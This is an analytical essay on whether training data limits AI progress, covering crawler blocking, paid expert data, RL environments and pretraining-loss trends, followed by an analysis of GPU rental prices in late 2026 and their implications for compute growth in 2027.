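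Websites have meanwhile been restricting AI crawlers. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training datasets, found that within about a year, site owners had fully closed around 5% of the tokens in C4, the large web dataset that Muennighoff and colleagues used, to AI crawlers. Among C4's most actively maintained sources, the figure was 28%. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on sites that newly joined it, and started testing a system that lets owners charge crawlers for each visit.

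A 5% loss is tiny beside the 16-fold uncertainty in the size of the indexed web. A 28% loss among the best sources is more serious, since those are the pages that survive filtering. But the closures are mostly evidence of what site owners want. Site owners lose readers when a chatbot answers in their place, and they pay for the bandwidth that crawlers use, so they would have reason to block crawlers even if developers had plenty of text. Blocking also doesn't remove the copies that developers already hold, so it hurts a new company that has to start crawling now far more than OpenAI or Google. Web text can therefore be scarce for some developers but not others.

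### Experts, practice environments and private records

The fastest-growing spending in 2025 was on material that had never been on the web. Reuters reported that Surge AI, which hires people to write and grade training examples, had more than $1 billion of revenue in 2024. Mercor, which finds doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals for the same kind of work, was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day by October 2025, or about $550 million a year. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, another such company, in June 2025. That price is poor evidence of demand for data, because Meta also hired Scale's chief executive to run its AI work.

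Developers pay experts tens of thousands of times as much per token as a cheap model costs, which they would not do if ordinary text were good enough. This looks like a shortage of people who can write a good tax opinion and explain how to grade it, rather than a shortage of text. Unlike the stock of web pages from 2015, the supply of such people can grow with pay, since a higher hourly rate brings in more lawyers within weeks.

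Developers also buy reinforcement-learning environments. These are practice settings, such as a copy of an online shop or a broken piece of software, in which a model attempts a task and a program scores the result. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That would be about 6% of Anthropic's compute spending at the rate of the first half of 2026.

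IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of models' pretraining loss, a measure of error in predicting text, with their scores on a general index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks, therefore added 22 points, more than twice the 10 points from better text prediction. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a similar pattern, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

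This suggests a change in what developers want. They could have had trillions of unused tokens in 2025 and still bought environments, because environments were the better purchase. Environments can also run short. Developers can reuse one as often as they like, but a model that solves every task in it has little left to learn from it, so each stronger model needs harder ones. If spending on environments rises quickly from here, that may reflect how fast models master them as much as any shortage of people to build them.

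Private records are the last large reserve of training data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and that using them would delay running out of data by only about a year and a half. They doubt that anyone could use much of this text, since it is lower in quality, belongs to rival companies, and comes from people who never agreed to have AI models trained on it.

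Developers have sought narrower kinds of data. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on users' conversations unless they opted out. In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload documents, spreadsheets and other real work from past jobs to see how its agents compare with human professionals. A spreadsheet from a real job shows what an employer asked for and accepted, which few public web pages do. Developers would be unlikely to risk a dispute over someone else's confidential files for a few thousand documents if they only needed more text.

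None of this spending is large next to the compute bills. This may be because data isn't a binding limit and more of it would add little, or because developers would buy far more good data but can't find it at a reasonable price. The prices for experts point towards a shortage of specialised data, while the low cost of repeating data and generating synthetic text points towards other data not being a binding limit.

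### Does the falling loss rule out a data limit?

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, bears more directly on the question. Written by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code held out of training. The loss is in log-perplexity, the logarithm of the perplexity measure above. The table adds figures that IT之家 reports.

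| Model | Date | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 |
| The model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 2026 | About 0.76 |

With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.91 means that the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 40%, and 0.76 means about 47%. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach that range five or six months after reaching 0.76, although a trend based on less than a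 year of models is a weak basis for a forecast.

Raschka (2026) interprets the record as showing that pre-training is still not plateauing. The record is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the data-shortage argument, in which developers run out of text and the loss stops falling. Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, also falls over time.

But a developer can run into a data limit while its loss is still falling. As an invented example, suppose a model has an unavoidable loss of 0.55 in the Chinchilla formula, a model-size term of 0.18 and a data term of 0.12, for a total loss of 0.85, and both exponents are 0.3. The table shows how different uses of extra compute would affect the loss.

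| Change | Compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 0.850 |
| Four times as many weights, same data | 4× | 0.789 |
| Four times as much fresh data, same weights | 4× | 0.809 |
| Four passes over the same data, same weights | 4× | 0.811 |
| Four times the weights and four times the fresh data | 16× | 0.748 |
| Unlimited weights, same data | No limit | 0.670 |

Without any new text, this developer can reduce its loss from 0.85 to 0.79 by training a larger model, and reduce it further with a still larger one. It would notice the data limit only gradually, as each increase in model size reduced the loss by less. Four passes over the same text are almost as good as one pass over four times as much, so the shadow price of new data would stay close to zero for some time after the developer had trained on all the available text.

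The 2026 drop could have come from more compute, better methods or better data, and there isn't enough public information to tell which. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller degree to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and made a few larger runs in quick succession. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly described a model from around March as two years of research coming together. gw considers this the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. The timing fits well, though gw doesn't claim to be certain. If gw is right, the fast decline is partly a one-off and will slow once OpenAI has caught up.

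Better methods alone could account for much of the progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls, and they cluster around three- to fourfold a year. These estimates can't show how much of the gain comes from methods alone, because they don't distinguish better training techniques from better-filtered datasets, which also reduce the compute needed. Villalobos and colleagues count such gains as a possible way around the data limit, but say they don't know what fraction comes from doing more with less data.

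The choice of test also matters. OpenAI measured the loss on code, where synthetic data is unusually useful because a computer can check machine-written examples by running them. A developer that added a lot of good code to its training mix would see its loss on this test fall steeply even if it had no ordinary prose left to add. But Lovelace and colleagues list code among the domains where high-quality data is scarcest, and if they are right, steady progress on code is stronger evidence against a shortage. Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the abilities of the oldest models, given what they trained on.

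There are also doubts about the measurement. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Fewer, longer tokens are each harder to predict, so the change may have hidden some progress between those two models, but it can't easily explain the drop two years later. Microsoft has also tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's sample with the same tokens and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Because a second company got nearly as far, it is less likely that OpenAI's progress came from a dataset nobody else has. Microsoft is not a typical company, though, because it owns GitHub, the largest collection of code in the world.

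The record is fairly good evidence that data had not stopped progress in pretraining by late 2026, the early end of the range Villalobos and colleagues gave. It is much weaker evidence about how much OpenAI would gain from another 10 trillion good tokens. Only the company's own experiments, varying the data while holding the model and methods fixed, could measure that gain.

Flat loss before 2026 does not by itself show that training data was running short. According to thezvi, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's capacity grew about ninefold over the two years to the end of 2025. A data shortage would be expected to produce this pattern, but if gw is right, very little of the new compute had gone into larger pretraining runs, which could also explain it.

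## Reading the indicators together: the market in late 2026

In November 2026, rents for Nvidia's newest chips fell after rising for most of the year, while Dell and Amazon still had more orders than they could fill. Rents alone cannot show whether the compute shortage was ending, because they can fall when owners install more chips, when customers leave, or when the chips on offer are not the ones renters want. Each cause affects the other indicators differently.

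### Price and quantity together

The number of chips rented helps distinguish new supply from weaker demand. Suppose a marketplace lists 1,000 chips and has rented out 900 of them at $8 an hour. If owners add 200 chips, the rent might drop to $7 and the number rented might rise to 1,000. If customers leave instead, the rent might drop to $7 too, but the number rented might fall to 780. Occupancy falls in both cases, to 83% and 78%, so someone who saw only the rent and the occupancy rate could easily confuse the two.

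Owners usually cut the rent before they let a chip stand idle, so when prices adjust quickly, weaker demand lowers the rent but leaves about the same number of chips rented. Falling rent therefore points to weaker demand even if the number of rented chips is flat, and to new supply only if that number rises.

In a mismatch, prices for different chips, places or block sizes move in different directions. The table shows what each indicator would look like in a shortage, a surplus and a mismatch.

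| Indicator | Shortage | Surplus | Mismatch | When it moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot rents | Rise for nearly all chips | Fall for nearly all chips | Rise for some chips or regions, fall for others | Early (days) |
| Prices of new contracts | Rise | Fall | Depend on block size and delivery date | Early (weeks) |
| Chips rented | Grow as fast as the stock | Grow more slowly than the stock, or fall | Grow in one part of the market only | Early, but rarely public |
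| Sublets and resales | Few, at high prices | Many, at a loss | Many in one region or for one chip | Early (weeks) |
| Extra charge for small, short rentals | High | Close to zero | Low, while large blocks get dearer | Early (weeks) |
| Usage limits | Tighter | Looser at all hours | Looser for some products only | Early (days) |
| Order books | Grow | Shrink as customers cancel | Grow while servers wait for buildings or licences | Late (quarters) |
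| Sold-out claims | Cover everything | Disappear | Cover large blocks only | Late (quarters) |

Order books lag the market because they reflect decisions customers made months ago, and some customers may have ordered twice. At the start of a downturn, rents would fall while order books were still growing. Dell's backlog is therefore weak evidence against a downturn that began in November.

### The price falls of November

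On 4 December SemiAnalysis posted that contract prices for B300s and GB300s had fallen 10% in November, the first monthly fall it had seen for many contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Ornn's spot figures come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a Chinese financial news agency's story reposted on a stock forum. Liquid Compute, a New York company building a trading platform for compute, has its own B300 index, according to newmoney's *Τα data centers της Ασίας στρέφονται στην αμερικανική αγορά*.

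| Chip | Tracker | Change | Period | Price at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 and GB300, contracts | SemiAnalysis | −10% | October to November | Not given |
| B300, spot | Ornn | −24% | Mid-October to late November | $10.87 |
| B300 | Liquid Compute | −7% | Late October to late November | $7.19 |
| H200, spot | Ornn | −16% | 11 to 23 November | $6.53 |
| B200, spot | Ornn | −8.8% | 8 to 24 November | $9.07 |

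The two B300 trackers are more than $3 apart, as expected from indexes that count different sellers and deals, but they moved in the same direction. Even after the fall, Liquid Compute's index was 58% above its level a year earlier, and Ornn's B200 index was 48% above its late-August level.

In the week to 28 November, the B300's implied rental price fell another 5.7%, but the H100's rose 2.1%, the B200's 4.7% and the H200's 14.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A general loss of demand should have lowered prices for the older chips too. But one week is limited evidence, especially in a market where a few deals can move the price.

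SemiAnalysis also told clients on 25 November that SpaceX had cut its quotes for small, short rentals of Blackwell chips by 20–35%, from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12 (IT之家, 2026). Longer leases seem to have become cheaper too. NOWnews, citing The Information, quotes an unnamed executive at a company that runs AI models for customers, who said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% in a few weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs a similar company called Featherless AI, reported a smaller drop. He had just agreed leases of three to five years on two Blackwell models at up to 20% below October's average. Cheah's figure deserves more weight because he gave his name and described his own deals, although a customer who bargains well can beat the average in any month.

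The same report describes an in-person trading event for GPU contracts, run by Haight Street Compute, where 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Some of the sellers were AI companies trying to sublet capacity they had leased. This is a useful sign because those companies evidently valued some of their chips at less than the market rent. The percentages are weaker evidence because nobody has published the split at an earlier event, and people stuck with an unwanted contract have more reason to attend than buyers who can call a cloud company.

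### The disputed H200 lease

The same SemiAnalysis note reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX was already offering them to others at about $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's spot price. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that neither company has confirmed this. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that SpaceX, Anthropic and Nvidia did not immediately respond to questions.

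The accounts also differ on dates. In CafeF's version, Anthropic might give up the chips after the middle of 2027, but SpaceX is offering them for delivery early that year. IT之家 reports that Anthropic executives told analysts the company's SpaceX agreement would not run past the second quarter of 2027. According to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, Musk said on 18 November that Anthropic was highly likely to keep renting and wanted another 10 gigawatts. He has an obvious interest in saying so, because Anthropic provided nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic may want to sound ready to leave while it negotiates.

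Even if the report is right, it is weak evidence about Anthropic's need for compute. Fifty thousand H200s have about the arithmetic capacity of 50,000 H100s, or roughly 4% of what Epoch AI estimated Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A company with new chips arriving every month could drop that many old ones and still be short of compute. The $5 offer is better evidence of what SpaceX expects. A low price for delivery next year partly reflects the chips' normal ageing, but SpaceX would have little reason to advertise it already if it thought H200 rents were about to rise.

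### Signs that the shortage continued

Dell took about $60 billion of new AI server orders for the second quarter in a row, so its orders have stopped growing, but its backlog is still growing. Jeff Clarke told an investor conference that he saw "no slowdown" and that Dell's pipeline of possible orders for the next five quarters was still growing, MarketBeat reported.

Amazon had sold most of its large blocks of capacity for 2027. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that engineers discussing Andy Jassy's statement also had trouble getting ordinary rented servers on demand, from Amazon and other providers. Ordinary servers mostly don't use AI chips, so their scarcity points to a shortage of memory, processors or data centre space.

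Musk said in reply to SemiAnalysis's December post that rents were rising "significantly" for large blocks of chips with good networks and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed mattered little. He also asked anyone with GB300s "actually online right now" to contact SpaceX, which wanted to run its Grok chatbot on rented chips so it could use the unrented part of its Colossus 2 site for training.

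SpaceX rents out large blocks of chips, so the first statement suits its business. The request to rent is somewhat more credible, because it undercuts the impression that SpaceX has chips to spare. But Musk named no price or quantity, and a public plea committed him to nothing. It is also odd to look for Blackwell chips while cutting the price of your own. SpaceX may have been trying to rent out pieces that its engineers could not easily use, or it may have cut its quotes to fill gaps between short leases. If the shortage of running chips were as severe as the plea suggests, SpaceX could have moved Grok onto the chips it was discounting.

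### Four explanations

The best evidence of weaker demand comes from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Its data cover payments by tens of thousands of American businesses to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to SpaceX资讯, spending on tokens rose 42% in July, 1.5% over August and September together, and 1.65% in October. Eric Glyman, Ramp's co-chief executive, concluded that price cuts were no longer increasing use enough to offset the lower prices, because many office tasks don't need a smarter model. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, warned that prices could come under more pressure if the reports of steep falls in rents were true. A senior trader at Goldman Sachs called oversupply the biggest medium-term risk.

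Ramp's later data weaken the case for spare compute. In the week to 15 November, spending was 12% higher than a month before, with 27% more tokens at prices 11% lower. If capacity for running agents grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI found, it grows about 14% a month, more slowly than these businesses' token use. But this comparison covers only one month, and the number of chips needed depends on which models the businesses chose. Flat spending also doesn't necessarily mean idle chips. If prices halve and spending stays level, customers use twice as many tokens, and the developer may need more chips without earning more money to pay for them.

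On 15 November BIS (2026), the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department, announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting chips in other countries. It took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the final user has its headquarters in the United States (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also covers data centres anywhere that give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). It can even apply to chips installed earlier if the operator starts serving such a customer.

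A week later Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other partners to stop shipping servers to four of those countries (all but Brazil). CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story, reports that cloud companies had 90 days to obtain a licence but no guidance on how to apply. Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a Singapore company's project to serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) describes the halt as temporary, but CNA's sources were not sure it was.

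The halt and the rule affect rents elsewhere in different ways. A server held in a warehouse can't be used until Nvidia's partners redirect it, but a data centre that has lost its Chinese tenant can offer running chips to Americans at once. Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, said that operators across Asia were doing this through brokers and that he expected a temporary rise in supply. Sean Johnstone of Goldman Sachs saw an unusual number of installed B300s for sale after the rule, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026). Inside China, one reseller said B300 rents had risen nearly 10% since mid-November. If prices rise on one side of a border and fall on the other, that is strong evidence of a mismatch.

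Indian Defense News cites research that puts remote data centres at about 24% of China's AI compute. If the chips inside China are about 10% of the world's, the remote ones are about another 3%. By the earlier formula for chip rents, 3% more supply lowers the rent by about 6% if the elasticity of demand is 0.5. The effect on the open rental market could be much larger, because most of the world's chips are on long contracts or used by their owners. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates the trade affected at $11 billion or more in 2026, about 3% of Nvidia's expected revenue for its fiscal year.

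The timing fits less well. Ornn's B300 price peaked in mid-October, a month before the rule, and the B200 and H200 peaked on 8 and 11 November. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia was already requiring partners abroad to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese, so some operators may have started looking for new tenants before the rule. That might explain the November peaks, but it is an unconvincing explanation for the B300's. The arrival of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which compete most directly with the B300, is a plausible cause of its earlier decline.

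New Street Research, an investment research firm, holds that SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices close to what Anthropic and Google pay. Google's lease supports this, since it works out to about $11.46 an hour for each chip, within SpaceX's new range of $10–12. But small customers had been paying extra because chips were hard to find, so the loss of that extra charge is a sign that small blocks had become easier to get. New Street's account also covers only SpaceX and does not explain why Cheah's multi-year leases became cheaper.

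Musk is the main source for the view that the market is split by cluster size, and no index tracks blocks of more than 5,000 chips. The view fits Amazon's position, since Amazon has sold its big blocks and held back some capacity for small customers. The split could also result from the export rule if the displaced Asian capacity is spread across many small sites.

These explanations can all be partly true. The table shows what data would separate them.

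| Data | Weaker demand | Diverted servers | Small prices moving to bulk rates | Split by cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300s rented outside China | Flat or falling | Rising | Little change | Rising, mostly in large blocks |
| Contract prices above 5,000 chips | Fall | Fall slightly | Unchanged | Rise |
| Gap between Chinese and American rents | Unchanged | Widens | Unchanged | Unchanged |
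| Tokens sold, adjusted for model size | Slow down | No change in trend | No change in trend | No change in trend |
| Small-block rents by spring 2027 | Keep falling | Recover as chips find tenants | Settle near bulk rates | Stay low |

The number of B300s being rented would be the most useful indicator, but only marketplaces and cloud companies have it. Outsiders can see the gap between Chinese and American rents, which supports the diversion of servers as an explanation, and Ramp's token data, which were mixed. On this evidence, diversion probably explains a good part of the fall in late November, but something else, perhaps Rubin, started it.

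### A Bayesian update, done twice

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine signs that point in different directions. For two rival hypotheses,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the sign if the first is true ÷ probability of the sign if the second is true).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose at the end of October a forecaster gave a 25% chance that the rental market would loosen generally by mid-2027, and a 75% chance that it would stay tight apart from local gluts, so the odds of loosening were 1 to 3, or 0.33. The likelihoods below are invented. They allow for a 20% chance that contract prices would fall 10% even in a tight market, for example because of an export rule.

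| Sign | Probability if loosening | Probability if tight | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance of loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 0.33 | 25% |
| Contract prices fall 10% | 60% | 20% | 3 | 1.00 | 50% |
| SpaceX cuts its quotes | 50% | 25% | 2 | 2.00 | 67% |
| Dell's orders stay at $60 billion | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 1.50 | 60% |

The forecaster now thinks that loosening is more likely than not. But multiplying the ratios assumes that, once one knows which hypothesis is true, each sign is independent of the others. The contract prices and the SpaceX quotes both come from SemiAnalysis, and SpaceX is such a large landlord that its cuts may have lowered other sellers' prices. If the two signs are copies of one piece of news, the SpaceX cut adds nothing and its ratio is 1, not 2. The odds are then

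0.33 × 3 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.75,

or a 43% chance of loosening. The forecaster has gone from "probably" to "probably not" without changing any opinion about what a price cut means.

The truth is probably in between. The right ratio for the second sign is its probability in a loosening market divided by its probability in a tight one, given that contract prices have already fallen. If those probabilities are 75% and 60%, the ratio is 1.25 and the chance of loosening is 48%.

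Press coverage makes it easier to count the same evidence more than once. IT之家, CafeF, Sen, SpaceX资讯 and NOWnews all relied on SemiAnalysis when they reported SpaceX's price cut. A reader who started at a probability of 25% and treated the five stories as independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would reach odds of 10.7, or 91%. Counting the SemiAnalysis note once gives 40%. The same mistake can exaggerate a shortage. OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans add to the order books of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so growth in the three backlogs is far from independent evidence.

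### What this implies for growth in 2027

November's chip rental prices can have little effect on the number of chips that come into use in the first half of 2027, because factories are already making most of those chips and buyers have signed contracts for them. Extrapolating from Epoch AI's figures gives a rough idea of how much growth is already under way. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including about 13 million that chip designers sold that year. If they sold 2.5 times as much in 2026, the total at the end of the year will be about 53 million. The table does not account for chips that owners retire.

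| Compute sold in 2027 | Total at the end of 2027 | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2026 | 87 million | 1.6-fold |
| 75% more | 112 million | 2.1-fold |
| 2.5 times as much | 137 million | 2.6-fold |

The middle row is based on Nvidia's forecast of its own revenue growth and the assumption that a dollar buys no more compute than in 2026. Even in the top row, where chip sales stop growing, the world's stock of compute rises by more than half.

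Sellers were still preparing for the faster cases. Observer reported that Jassy expects AWS's revenue to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double it in two years. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* reported that AWS plans to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs over the same period. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target* (2026) reported that AWS has also cut the time from signing a lease to having a site ready from about 30 months to 12. This lets it respond sooner to a shortage, or stop sooner if demand is weaker than expected. New Street expects SpaceX to nearly double its spending on AI processors in 2027, and SemiAnalysis thinks that new Blackwell projects still earn good returns at SpaceX's lower quotes.

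If lower rents slow growth in late 2027, they will most likely do so by making financing harder to get. Many neoclouds borrow against their chips, so they can borrow less when rents fall. SpaceX资讯 reports that the bonds of CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had dropped to record lows, and that Hewlett Packard Enterprise's finance arm would not lend to start-ups that rent out AI chips. If such companies cancel orders, large clouds and developers will probably take many of the chips, because Nvidia could not supply everyone who wanted them. The cancellations would then affect who owns the new compute more than the total amount.

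There is perhaps a four-in-five chance that the world's compute at least doubles in 2027, and a roughly even chance that renting it gets easier for everyone. Cheaper short-term chip rentals would matter most to a developer like Anthropic, which spent about $5 billion on them in the third quarter of 2026. If those rents fell by 20%, the same money would buy 25% more compute, and the company could loosen its usage limits or run more experiments without waiting for new data centres. Anthropic can give notice on its SpaceX leases from early 2027, and the 90 days for export licences run out around mid-February. By April outsiders should know whether customers have rented the displaced Asian chips and whether rents recovered when they did.
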